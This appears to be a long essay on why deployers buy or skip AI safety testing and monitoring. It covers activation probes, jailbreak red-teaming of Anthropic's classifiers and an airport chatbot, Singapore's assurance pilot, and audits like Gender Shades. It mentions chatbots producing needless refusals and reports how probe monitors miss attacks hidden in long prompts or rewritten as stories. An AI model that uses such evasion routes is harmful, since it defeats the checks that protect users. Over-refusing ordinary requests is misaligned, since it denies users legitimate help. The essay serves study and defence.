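The evidence on delay comes mostly from reasoning about the design. In Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Mark Bissell of Goodfire says that a probe adds "no extra latency really". This is close to true for a probe on a model that has to read the message anyway. Rakuten's filter also has to run the sidecar, and if the filter is meant to keep an address from a model provider, the sidecar must finish before the message is sent. That should still be much quicker than waiting for a large model to write a verdict.

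Rakuten deployed the filter, and Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, told Latent Space that it checks all user queries every day. It is a privacy filter, and a fine-tuned classifier that didn't use interpretability might have worked equally well. Goodfire argues that a probe is easier to extend, because once the sidecar is running, another probe costs almost nothing and leaves the existing ones unchanged, while a fine-tuned model needs retraining or a second model beside it. A retailer with such a filter could later add a probe to detect customers reporting a fire. This is the most plausible route from a commercial purchase to a safety measure, although the further work Deng mentions is help with training and customising models.

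### Whether the sparse features matter

Most other comparisons favour probes on raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 classification tasks to test whether a practitioner who already had five ordinary methods would gain from adding probes on sparse features. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. With plenty of clean data, the sparse probes were selected on 14 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered average performance. They did not improve average performance when data were scarce or one class was rare. They also did worse than plain logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often when the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

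Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in March 2025 on a task closer to safety, detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. They trained probes on some tricks for disguising harmful requests and tested them on others. Simple linear probes on raw activations were almost perfect even on the new tricks, while probes on sparse autoencoder features were distinctly worse. The team therefore made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority, though it had found them useful for spotting flaws in its training data. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) narrows the gap on unfamiliar data with a better training method, but raw activations still perform better.

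Deng of Goodfire told Latent Space that probes on raw activations had also done better for the company "in many cases", on properties such as hallucinations and harmful intent. She thinks Rakuten was an exception because its data were noisy. Noise probably isn't the whole explanation, because Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels and found no advantage for sparse features. Goodfire's study suggests other causes, including an unusually large gap between synthetic and real messages, the token-by-token task and the Japanese text. On English-only data from the training distribution, the sparse features did not beat raw activations.

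An English-speaking retailer therefore has little reason to pay extra for a sparse autoencoder. It should have the vendor test both kinds of probe, and a fine-tuned classifier, on its own messages. How the probe handles a long text can matter more than which numbers it uses. *Speculative Probing* (2026) describes a test in which a piece of personal data was inserted at random into half of a set of long documents. A probe that first compressed the whole document into one list of numbers was right 72% of the time, while a probe that kept track of positions was right on all 100 test documents. The task was artificial, but a retailer whose customers paste in long email threads has the same problem.

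### Probes inside Gemini and Claude

Developers can read their own models' activations, and Google and Anthropic have both reported running probes on live traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built detectors that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

Cost was the reason for choosing probes. Checking every request with a language model about as capable as the deployed one could double serving costs, whereas a probe reuses activations the deployed model has already computed. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini models acting as judges, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. In the best arrangement, the probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination appeared to make fewer errors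 than either alone, though the margins of error overlap.

A simple probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, because a short harmful request barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The team selected a probe that looks for the highest-scoring run of ten tokens, which missed 3% of these attacks. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

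When Kramár and colleagues set the threshold for raising a flag, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This is reasonable because attacks are rare. Suppose Gemini receives 1 million ordinary requests and 100 attacks, all of them short. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and missed 8.6% of short attacks, so it would flag 7,000 harmless requests and 91 attacks. Almost 99% of its flags would be wrong. Refusing every flagged request would annoy a lot of customers, so a company either tolerates more missed attacks or pays for a second check.

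Anthropic ran into the same two drawbacks with a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026), the first version added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, write that these drawbacks limited how far the first version could be deployed. The new version uses a probe to screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a stronger check. It adds about 1% to computing costs and flags 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic presents the 0.05% as a refusal rate from a month of deployment, but Cunningham and colleagues call it a "shadow deployment", which usually means that a system scores real traffic without blocking anything, so the figure is best read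 as the share of traffic the system would have refused.

The newer system also held up better under attack. In 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, testers found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all the target questions. So reducing a tool's overhead need not weaken it. Lower overhead can help spread protection against severe harms as well as everyday ones, since even a developer with a strong interest in preventing weapons misuse found an overhead of 23.7% hard to accept.

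The retailer may benefit from such probes without asking for them if its vendor uses a model that has them. But these two developers trained their probes on weapons and cyberattacks, so the probes don't protect against an invented returns period or a leaked address.

### Getting access to a model's internals

A retailer that rents a closed model receives only text and can't read the activations behind it. If it wants a probe of its own, it can try to persuade the developer to run one and send back only a score, which would keep the model's parameters private. A single shop has little bargaining power, but a software vendor that serves hundreds of shops has more and can also supply the examples needed to train the probe.

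Otherwise the retailer can use an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. As a sidecar, such a model can detect what is visible in the text, such as an address or a report of a fire, but not what happened inside the main model. If the agent quotes a returns period, for example, the sidecar cannot show whether the main model was unsure of it. Deng told Latent Space that models have some internal awareness of uncertainty, and that Goodfire was trying to use it to detect hallucinations. That requires a probe on the model that wrote the answer, so the retailer would have to run the agent itself on an open-weight model.

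Reading the internal activity of a very large model takes serious engineering. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire had to modify the software that runs the model, and each copy needed eight GPUs. Training a sparse autoencoder required activations from 3 billion tokens, about 33 terabytes after compression. Collecting them took six hours on ten eight-GPU machines. It would have taken roughly 350 days at 100 tokens a second, which Goodfire gives as a naive speed.

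Most of that expense comes from the sparse autoencoder. A linear probe needs only labelled examples, and Smith and colleagues trained theirs on about 4,000 prompts with a 9-billion-parameter model. A deployer with an open-weight model and a modest budget can therefore start with a linear probe. However, a developer's own monitoring, such as Anthropic's screening for weapons requests, does not come with a model the deployer runs on its own machines. A retailer that switched to a self-hosted model to gain a privacy probe could lose protection against severe misuse.

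Behavioural tests, such as the 300 conversations in which a tester tries to extract another customer's address, do not require access to the model's internals. They are the better starting point for most deployers that rent a closed model, though they cannot monitor each live conversation as a probe can.

### Explanations that a lender has to give

Lenders in the United States have to explain why they refuse credit, whether or not they care about AI safety. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to a statement of the specific reasons. A lender that scores applicants with a complicated model therefore has a reason to buy a tool that works out which factors lowered a score.

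Suppose an applicant scores 610 and the lender requires 640. The tool changes one of the applicant's details at a time to match a typical successful applicant and recalculates the score. A lower level of debt adds 25 points, a longer credit history adds 12, and a different length of employment adds 2. The lender's letter then gives high debt and a short credit history as the main reasons for the rejection.

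This meets a need the lender already has, but the letter does not show that the model predicts repayment well or treats different groups of applicants fairly. Changing two details together could also produce a different order of importance. A lender that only needs a reason for each letter has little incentive to look into any of this.

Older research on explanation tools found similar gaps between having a tool and using it well. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt et al., 2020) found that organisations used explanations mainly to help their own engineers debug models, and much less to inform the people the models affected. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020) found that data scientists often trusted such tools too much and misread their output. Both studies predate today's language-model agents, but they still give anyone selling an explanation tool a reason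 to ask who will read the explanations and to check that those people can recognise a wrong one.

### What a cheap tool leaves untested

A tool that a firm buys to cut costs will cover the harms that already cost it money. Rakuten's filter recognises four kinds of personal detail, so it could work perfectly and still miss an agent giving a customer dangerous advice about a heater. Leicht's distinction between assurance with a commercial market and evaluations of severe risks also applies here.

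The purchase can even reduce coverage. A language model told to report anything alarming may flag a burning heater even if nobody thought to list heaters. If the retailer replaces the language model with a probe for addresses, it saves $54,000 but loses that chance. Keeping the language model on a random 1% of conversations would cost $600 a year and catch common failures, but it would miss nearly all the rare ones. If one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, the retailer has 20 such conversations a year, and the sample would catch one about every five years. To find rare failures sooner, a tester has to write dangerous test conversations.

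A seller could put that test in the same contract as the detector. In the earlier example, the detector alone leaves the retailer $54,000 better off. The test costs $60,000 and saves the retailer $24,000, so buying both leaves it only $18,000 better off, and it will buy the detector separately if it can. The bundle therefore works only if the seller refuses to sell the detector separately and no competitor offers it alone.

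Comparing what the tool detects with the deployer's own answer about the worst thing its system could do shows whether severe harms have dropped out of view. If the two don't overlap, the tool does not address those harms, however well it performs. A contract that limits price and delay but not missed cases suggests that the buyer was thinking about costs. After launch, a warning sign is that somebody raises the threshold because of complaints about false alarms and nobody recounts the misses. The clearest sign is that a safety test budgeted before the tool arrived has since disappeared, especially if staff who are asked about testing reply that they already have a monitor.

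## Lowering the cost with free tools, built-in checks and subsidised tests

The household-goods retailer turns down a safety test that costs $60,000 a year and saves it $24,000. An outsider who cannot change how much the retailer would lose in an incident can try to lower the test's price. Releasing free testing software takes the least effort. Building the test into software the retailer already uses is harder, because somebody has to persuade the software's maker. Supplying a tester takes the most work, because a person has to spend time on every system.

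Free tools, built-in checks and subsidised tests are all forms of supply-push, so they lower the cost of the test, C, but do not change the deployer's share of the harm.

### Free evaluation tools

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, released a free testing framework called Inspect in 2024. Users write tests in the programming language Python, each with a set of inputs, a procedure for running the model on them and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect can also give a model tools and let it act in an isolated environment. The retailer could use it to run the 300 conversations in which a tester tries to get another customer's address. Someone would still have to write the conversations, connect Inspect to a copy of the agent and set up a dummy order system.

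Project Moonshot takes less skill to use. It comes from AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). According to the foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user connects Moonshot to the application, picks a risk such as "Data Disclosure", chooses a number of prompts and clicks "Run". A second language model judges the answers, and Moonshot grades the application from A to E. The tests also cover hallucination, undesirable content and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, according to the foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*.

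A retailer's agent could get an A for data disclosure and still give out customers' addresses, because a general set of prompts includes none of the shop's order numbers or refund rules. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, makes a similar complaint about paid testers in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). He says many of them may just run public datasets or generic attack prompts against a client's system, which is a useful start but not enough. Leung sells customised tests, so he has an interest in saying this, but the retailer example suggests he is right.

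A free tool therefore removes only a small part of the cost. If software licences account for $5,000 of the retailer's $60,000 cost, free software lowers it to $55,000, and the retailer still declines.

Download counts are weak evidence of whether deployers use these tools. A company that automatically reinstalls a testing package every time a programmer changes the company's code, 50 times a working day, would produce about 1,000 downloads a month. Students, researchers and model developers download the same packages. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has moved its own evaluations to Inspect, which is good evidence that specialists find it useful but doesn't show whether retailers do. To count deployers, a tool's maker would have to ask users whether they had run it on an application their own organisation uses, and what they did with the result.

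Some deployers try free tools. Before Changi General Hospital in Singapore joined a testing pilot, it had scored its AI-written medical summaries with a popular open-source tool, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025). The hospital then worried that the scores might not match its own doctors' judgement, so it had a free tool but lacked a reason to trust the results.

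### Checks inside software that staff already use

The best-known evidence for building a check into existing work comes from Infer, a program used on ordinary software at Facebook, not from AI testing. Infer reads code without running it and reports likely bugs, such as a missing value that would crash an app. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), by Distefano, Fähndrich, Logozzo and O'Hearn, who worked on such tools at the company, describes its use there.

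In 2014 the team ran Infer every night over the company's Android code. It picked 20 to 30 of the warnings and assigned them to the engineers who seemed best placed to fix them. The engineers fixed almost none, although the team believed fewer than 20% of the warnings were false. The team then had Infer comment on each code change when an engineer submitted it for review. Engineers fixed over 70% of these warnings, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same as before.

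An engineer who gets a warning from a nightly list has to stop their current work and remember how older code was supposed to behave. When the warning appears during code review, the engineer still has the change in mind and expects to correct it before it goes live. A review warning also reaches the right person automatically, because it goes to whoever wrote the change.

This was not a controlled experiment. The nightly list covered old code, some of which had presumably run for months without trouble, while the review comments covered new code, so engineers may have had better reasons to ignore the nightly warnings. But the engineers and the tool were the same, and a rise from nearly zero to 70% is too large for the difference in code alone to explain.

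In terms of the retailer's inequality, Infer's new position mainly raised r, the fraction of the risk that a test removes. A test that detects the faults behind half of the retailer's risk saves nothing if staff fix none of those faults, and $21,000 a year if they fix 70%. A campaigner who can fund either a better test or a better place to show its results should probably fund the better place first.

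The same idea would work for an AI agent. The vendor could run the 300 conversations automatically whenever someone edits the agent's instructions, connects it to a new tool or switches it to a newer model. The person making the change would see the failures before customers did. The higher rate of testing among hospitals that use the leading records vendor is consistent with built-in checks increasing testing, though those hospitals may differ in other ways, such as size.

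Several things made the job easier at Facebook. Infer points to a line of code, and the engineer who wrote it can change it. A failed conversation shows that the agent gave out an address but not why, and the retailer's staff may have no way to repair the model. Infer also gives the same result every time for the same code, while an agent may refuse a request in one run and grant it in the next, so the vendor has to run each conversation several times and decide how many failures to accept. An update from the model company can also change the agent without anyone at the vendor or the retailer submitting anything for review, so the tests need to run on a schedule as well.

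Facebook also owned both Infer and the code it checked, so nobody had to persuade a separate company to install the tool. The case is evidence that people fix more faults when warnings arrive at the right moment, but it doesn't show that an unwilling vendor will add the check. The vendor needs its own reason to do that, such as fewer complaints from the shops it supplies.

### Singapore's pilot, which supplied the testers

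AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. Companies signed up that month, testing ran through March and April, and the organisers presented the lessons in May (AI Verify Foundation, *Global AI Assurance Pilot*). In the pilot, 17 organisations with AI applications worked with 16 specialist testing firms (AI Verify Foundation, *Assurance Pilot Main Report*, 2025). About half of the 33 were in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including France, Canada and the United States.

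The organisers describe all 17 organisations as deployers, but five had built their applications for business clients to use, which makes them vendors, like the company that sells the retailer its agent. The pilot therefore reached about 12 deployers in the usual sense, including a hospital, an airport and several banks.

Every application had to use a language model or a similar model and be live or on its way to launch. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or used the application, and had to run technical tests on the whole application. Reviewing paperwork or testing only the underlying model did not count. Some pairs had already found each other, and the foundation introduced the rest.

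The published accounts are vague about money. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), a guide to the programme that followed the pilot, implies that some testers worked for free in the pilot and warns that they may now want to be paid. The foundation does not charge for guidance or introductions. In 2025 it was also working towards paying part of the testers' fees for deployers, with preference for tests done in Singapore.

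Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, seven of them only in a trial version or with selected users. Twelve served the organisation's own staff, and 12 had a person checking the output. All the participants had volunteered, so the pilot shows what happens when organisations interested in testing get help, but provides little evidence about those that see no reason to test.

Inaccurate or incomplete output was the most common concern, in 15 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of industry or company rules were next, in nine each. Security and the disclosure of private data were concerns in only three each, although a leaked address is one of the retailer's main worries. This pattern fits Leicht's argument, since a bank that uses AI to summarise documents notices inaccuracy at once and bears the consequences itself.

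Most testers used a few hundred test cases, but two used tens or even hundreds of thousands. Many pairs spent a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds of hours. At an invented rate of $150 an hour, 50 to 100 hours costs $7,500 to $15,000, far less than the retailer's $60,000. A $15,000 test would pay for itself if it removed a quarter of the retailer's risk. A small test may not remove that much, but based on these figures, a deployer should probably ask for a quotation before assuming it can't afford testing.

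The organisers did not ask to see the results, which probably made it easier to recruit volunteers, because confidentiality lowers D, the expected harm to the deployer from what a test may reveal. Confidentiality also means that nobody outside each pair knows how many serious faults the testers found or how many the deployers fixed. The pilot therefore produced good evidence about the cost and difficulty of testing, but almost none about its benefits.

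### One test from start to finish

Changi General Hospital had an application that read a patient's colonoscopy and tissue reports, picked out facts such as the number and size of polyps, and recommended when the patient should return. The recommendation was supposed to follow American clinical guidelines. The test solved an existing problem for the hospital, which wanted to use the application widely without having a person check every summary and needed an automatic score it could trust to do so.

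SoftServe, a consulting and software firm, tested the application. Hospital staff and medical specialists prepared about 100 anonymised past reports and recorded the correct facts and recommendation for each. They changed the application's instructions slightly so that it returned eight key facts in a fixed format. Meanwhile, SoftServe wrote the guidelines as rules in a computer program.

SoftServe compared the application's facts and recommendations with the specialists'. It also checked that the application's facts were consistent with one another. For example, an application that reports no growths of a certain kind should not give a size for the largest one. Finally, it used the coded guidelines to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts the application had extracted. Ordinary program code ran all of these checks, so SoftServe didn't need a second language model as a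 judge.

The error rates are confidential, but AI Verify Foundation published some of what the pair learned. Sometimes the application got a fact wrong but still made the right recommendation, because different findings can lead to the same advice. Testing only the final recommendation would not have caught these errors, which could have led to wrong advice for another patient. SoftServe's own coded rules also missed a few unusual cases.

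The work took about 30 hours across both organisations, and the computing costs were minimal. But 100 reports is a small sample. An application that gets 3% of reports wrong still has about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right, and the hospital's reports varied more than 100 could capture.

Keeping the check in use was harder. The application's platform did not support this kind of automatic check, so the hospital would have needed either substantial integration work or extra steps for the application's users, which would have made the check another nightly list. Busy specialists would also have had to keep labelling new examples.

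### What got in the way

The organisers recorded the obstacles that the pairs met. Some met several.

| Obstacle | Applications affected, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Finding or creating suitable test data | 13 |
| Connecting to the application, or its speed | 5 |
| Confidentiality, privacy or security | 5 |
| No detailed record of the application's intermediate steps | 4 |
| Getting time from subject experts | 4 |
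| Different results when repeating a test | 3 |

Free software would help with few of these problems. The hardest part was deciding what counts as a good or bad answer in a particular organisation and then producing realistic examples of each. The testers also did not seem to lack software, since ten used their own proprietary platforms and the others combined custom scripts with code they already had.

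A deployer can still have a lot of work to do when somebody else supplies the tester. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes a test of AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot for answering travellers' questions. The French firm PRISM Eval sent the chatbot about 27,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, on subjects such as violence and illegal activities. PRISM Eval and the airport's team each spent about 50 hours on the test, and the chatbot's developer needed about a week to build and document a connection between the chatbot and PRISM Eval's system.

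If that week was 40 hours, the airport's side did nearly two thirds of the work. With the same split, the retailer would pay about $39,000 of its $60,000 for a "free" test. It would still decline, because the test saves it only $24,000.

PRISM Eval could report how many steps it took, on average, to get an undesirable answer, but the industry has no accepted threshold for how robust a chatbot should be, so the airport had to judge the result against its own expectations. A second tester, Guardrails AI, simulated about 100 conversations with ordinary customers on each topic. It looked for invented facts, toxic language and needless refusals. A chatbot can produce many needless refusals if its owner focuses only on attacks.

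### Whether the deployers came back

The pilot led to an open-ended programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. A deployer applies, meets possible testers and chooses one "based on commercial discussions", according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance*. The pair then has three months to finish the test and write a case study. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports a total of 30 applications by May 2026 and lists 13 in the latest group, including a retailer's customer-service chatbot. The total probably includes the pilot's 17 applications, since 17 and 13 make 30. If so, the Sandbox tested 13 applications in about ten months, fewer than the pilot tested in two months.

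Three of the pilot's 17 organisations are also in the latest group, each with a different tester. Changi General Hospital tested a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about clinical guidelines. NCS, a technology company that tested a coding assistant in the pilot, tested a careers chatbot this time. Fourtitude, a Malaysian vendor, again tested a customer-support chatbot.

The three returns for second tests are the nearest thing to evidence that supplying a test creates lasting demand. They are encouraging, since organisations rarely repeat an exercise they found useless. But AI Verify Foundation does not say who paid for the second tests, and the known facts do not show that any deployer later bought testing at full price. Some may have done so privately, in which case the three returns understate the pilot's effect.

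The entry rules also make the Sandbox a poor place to look for repeat business. According to AI Verify Foundation, an application must add something new to what the organisers already know, such as an untested industry or type of risk. That is sensible for a programme designed for learning, but a retailer that only wanted to repeat last year's test after a model update might not qualify.

AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants in the pilot asked for more training, common standards, automation and a way to recognise competent testers. In it, Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval complained of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" of testing, especially for organisations without much expertise or large security budgets.

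IMDA turned some of the lessons from the pilot into a voluntary guide, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which also draws on comments from more than 60 companies. In October 2026 it added a kit for AI agents, which covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). This kit is meant for systems like the retailer's agent, which can look up orders and issue refunds.

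The foundation has also begun to accredit testing firms, which should make it easier for a deployer to choose one. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the scheme among the initiatives that IMDA announced on 14 October, and the foundation has named a first batch of accredited firms. Accreditation is free for firms and lasts 12 months. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* explains that the foundation vouches for a firm's competence within a stated scope, not for the safety of the systems it tests, and that a test does not cover later changes to a system.

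### An audit method without an incentive to use it

Tests like the hospital's examine what a system produces. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype process from Carnegie Mellon University that is meant to also examine how an organisation decided to build the system and how it oversees it. The researchers prefer "assurance" to "audit" because they want something voluntary and constructive that an organisation can use throughout a project instead of after a failure.

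The assessor starts by working out who leads, designs, builds, introduces and uses the system, and whom it affects. A chart shows which of these people are responsible for each stage, from the original idea to monitoring after launch. The assessor interviews them with a prepared set of questions and collects data, code and documents. Using a scoring table, the assessor then rates each part of the work on four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate scores for the process and its results. The final report recommends improvements and assigns an overall grade. The lowest grade means the organisation did not give the assessor enough access to judge.

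The team tried the process on two systems. One labelled business documents at a large private firm, which had already retired it. The team interviewed four employees and learned that managers had pushed for the project partly to show that the firm was doing something with AI. One designer said they had built "something that no one was asking for". The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The team interviewed seven people there, including a user of the system who wanted to know how the model affected people later on but had no way to find out.

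These are real problems, and a test of the model alone would probably have missed them. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge two limits. They did not collect the systems' data or performance records, so they tested only the half of their method that relies on interviews. They also studied decisions the organisations had already made, so they could not show that the process improves a system.

Kim and colleagues then showed the method to six specialists in assurance, auditing or governance. Most thought it sound and easy to learn, but one, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. The lawyer said internal teams know the business better. Kim and colleagues conclude that the incentives to go through such a process "are not currently present".

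Each interview lasted one or two hours, so the document firm spent at most eight hours on them. The assessors' work would cost more, but the interviews alone would not deter a large company. The lawyer's doubts seem to be about what the company would gain from an outsider's opinion, and a cheaper process would not answer them. Kim and colleagues suggest reducing costs by assessing a system before anyone builds it. Stopping the document tool at that stage would have saved the firm most of what it spent. That saving benefits the firm directly and is probably a better sales argument than trust in AI.

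Studies often find a lack of incentives. Partnership on AI's *Closing the assurance divide* (2026) lists insufficient market incentives, alongside scarce skills and infrastructure, as barriers in developing countries. Free tools and training can help with skills and infrastructure.

### Britain's plan to build a market

The British government has concentrated on the firms that sell assurance. In 2024 it announced an AI assurance platform, meant to put guidance and tools in one place, including a self-assessment tool for smaller organisations. Its 2025 roadmap added funding and a plan to make AI assurance a profession. DSIT promised to form a consortium of professional and standards bodies. In its first year, the consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills assurers need and map the information they need from clients. A registration or certification scheme for individuals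 could follow.

DSIT considered accrediting testing firms, as Singapore now does, and certifying their methods. It decided that the market was too young for either, because best practice was still changing and testers combine methods differently for each client. Singapore avoids part of this problem by accrediting firms only for particular services and making them reapply every year. Its approach gives deployers something to use now, while Britain's may produce better-trained assurers later but offers little to a deployer looking for a tester this year.

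The roadmap also set up an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to identify and deal with the risks of highly capable AI systems. Its first round was due to open in spring 2026. Most of the money would help people invent tests, but DSIT said it would also look into using the fund to pilot new assurance methods with organisations that are adopting AI. Those pilots would be closer to what Singapore did.

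The government's figures do not yet show whether its roadmap is working. DSIT estimates that the British assurance market was worth £1.01 billion in 2024 and could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to the use of AI. The first number predates the roadmap, and the second is a projection. Neither measures how many deployers bought a test, and a market can grow because a few banks spend more while most retailers still spend nothing. The platform, the consortium and the fund all make assurance easier to sell or find, but they do not give deployers a reason to buy it.

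### Running a pilot that outlasts its subsidy

When a pilot fails, it is usually because testing stops once the subsidy ends. Suppose the retailer's $60,000 cost consists of $40,000 for the tester and $20,000 for its own staff's time. If a charity pays the tester, the retailer takes part because it spends $20,000 and saves $24,000. The next year the charity leaves, the retailer's cost returns to $60,000, and it stops testing. That may be the right decision for the firm even if its managers liked the test.

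The outcome is different if the retailer can reuse work from the first test. Once it has its 300 conversations, scoring rules and a working connection to the agent, a repeat might cost $20,000 in total, which would make it worth buying every year without a subsidy. A subsidy can also have a lasting effect by correcting a mistaken belief. A retailer that had put the chance of an incident at 1% may raise that estimate after watching its own agent give out an address.

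The organiser can divide the first bill in different ways. The figures below continue the example.

| Arrangement | What the retailer pays | What its agreement shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Its own staff's time | It will spend time on a test | Says little about whether it would ever buy one |
| Shared cost | Staff time and up to $4,000 of the fee | It puts some money value on the test | Loses firms whose failures mostly harm other people |
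| Refundable | Staff time and a deposit, returned once it has fixed serious faults and repeated the test | It expects to act on the result | A firm that needs its vendor to make repairs may lose the deposit through no fault of its own |

For a first pilot, a free test with a refundable deposit is probably the best choice. Firms with little to lose from an incident are more likely to stay in the programme if the test is free, and the deposit gives them a reason to fix what the tester finds. The refund should never depend on passing, because the retailer would then want an easy test. Sharing the cost makes more sense when the organiser wants to know whether a market exists, since a firm that won't pay $4,000 is unlikely to pay $40,000 later.

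A pilot could then run as follows.

1. Ask each applicant who can change the system or switch it off. If nobody can, help it renegotiate its contract with the vendor first.
2. Choose one or two harms, and have the deployer's own experts write down what counts as a failure and how many failures are too many. Do this before the tester sees any results, and allow plenty of time for it. In Singapore, deciding what to test and how left the pairs with limited time to run the tests.
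3. Arrange a test copy of the system, the vendor's permission and a confidentiality agreement before the testing period starts.
4. Put the deployer's hours in the budget, including the experts' time, and offer to pay for some of them if the deployer is small.
5. Agree in writing that the deployer keeps the test cases and scoring rules, and get a price for the second test before the first begins.
6. Have the vendor or the deployer's technical staff run the cases automatically after each change to the system, and send failures to the person who made the change.
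7. Collect the number of serious faults found and fixed from every participant, in confidence if necessary. A year after the subsidy ends, ask whether the deployer has tested again and who paid.

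## Testing a system without being asked and publishing the result

A pilot only helps deployers that agree to take part. If a system is open to the public, an outsider can test it without the company's agreement, tell the company what went wrong and publish the result, naming the company.

Once an outsider tests a firm's system uninvited and sends the firm transcripts showing a fault, a written record exists, and the firm can't avoid knowing about the fault even if it would prefer not to. Repairing it is then usually the cheapest option.

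Bad publicity may get the retailer to fix an address leak, but it is less likely to make the retailer buy tests of its own. It can raise the share of the harm that the retailer bears, but that share would have to rise from 30% to more than 75% before a $60,000 test that prevents $80,000 of harm saved the retailer money.

### How an uninvited test works

Suppose a consumer group wants to know whether shops' customer-service agents give out addresses. It needs agents that anyone can talk to, and it should test several shops, because a company that sees its competitors in the same table has more reason to respond. (Hospital chatbots that talk to patients would be another good target.)

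The group opens two accounts at each shop, orders something cheap on both, and tries to get the second account's address while logged in to the first. That way it never asks for a real customer's details.

Before starting, the group writes down its 300 conversations, the rule for scoring a reply and the number of leaks that counts as a failure, and leaves a dated copy with somebody independent. Otherwise it could keep trying until an agent leaked. It also has to make the same number of attempts at each shop. An agent that leaks in 1% of attempts has about a 95% chance of leaking at least once in 300 attempts but about a 40% chance in 50, so two shops with identical agents could get very different write-ups.

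The group then sends each shop its transcripts privately, with a publication date, so that the shop has a chance to correct mistakes and fix the fault. It should also send the transcripts to the vendor and the model company, if it can identify them, because the shop may be unable to repair the agent itself. On the publication date, the group publishes the names, the results, the shops' replies and any repairs. Some months later it tests again.

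### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known case is Gender Shades, an audit by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. In May 2017 they tested three products that classify faces in photographs as male or female, sold by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. Customers use these products through an API, which lets their own software send in pictures and receive answers, so the researchers could test them with the access any customer has.

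They used their own collection of photographs of members of parliament, in which 44.6% of the faces were women's and 46.4% had darker skin. In some widely used collections, as few as 5.4% of the people had darker skin, so a product could do badly on darker-skinned people and still score well overall.

On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed. *The New York Times* reported the results, with names, 52 days later. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190, apparently counted from the private notice.

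In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the same photographs, which none of the companies had received. They added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. The table gives the overall error rate and the gap between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

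| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

Darker-skinned women had the highest error rate at every company in 2018. Their error rate had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three companies named in the first audit. It was 31.37% at Amazon and 22.50% at Kairos.

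IBM was the fastest to respond, but its system still misclassified 16.97% of darker-skinned women in the repeat test. IBM's own version of the test produced an error rate of 3.46% because it counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%. Disputes like this are a good reason to set the scoring rule in advance and publish it.

All five companies were vendors. The deployers were the businesses and police forces that used their products, and they could get a better product without asking anyone for a test. This is a strong argument for auditing vendors first, since one fix can reach hundreds of deployers. But Gender Shades provides no evidence that publicly naming a deployer, such as a shop or hospital, would have the same effect, or that the vendors' customers began testing products themselves.

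### Did being named make the difference?

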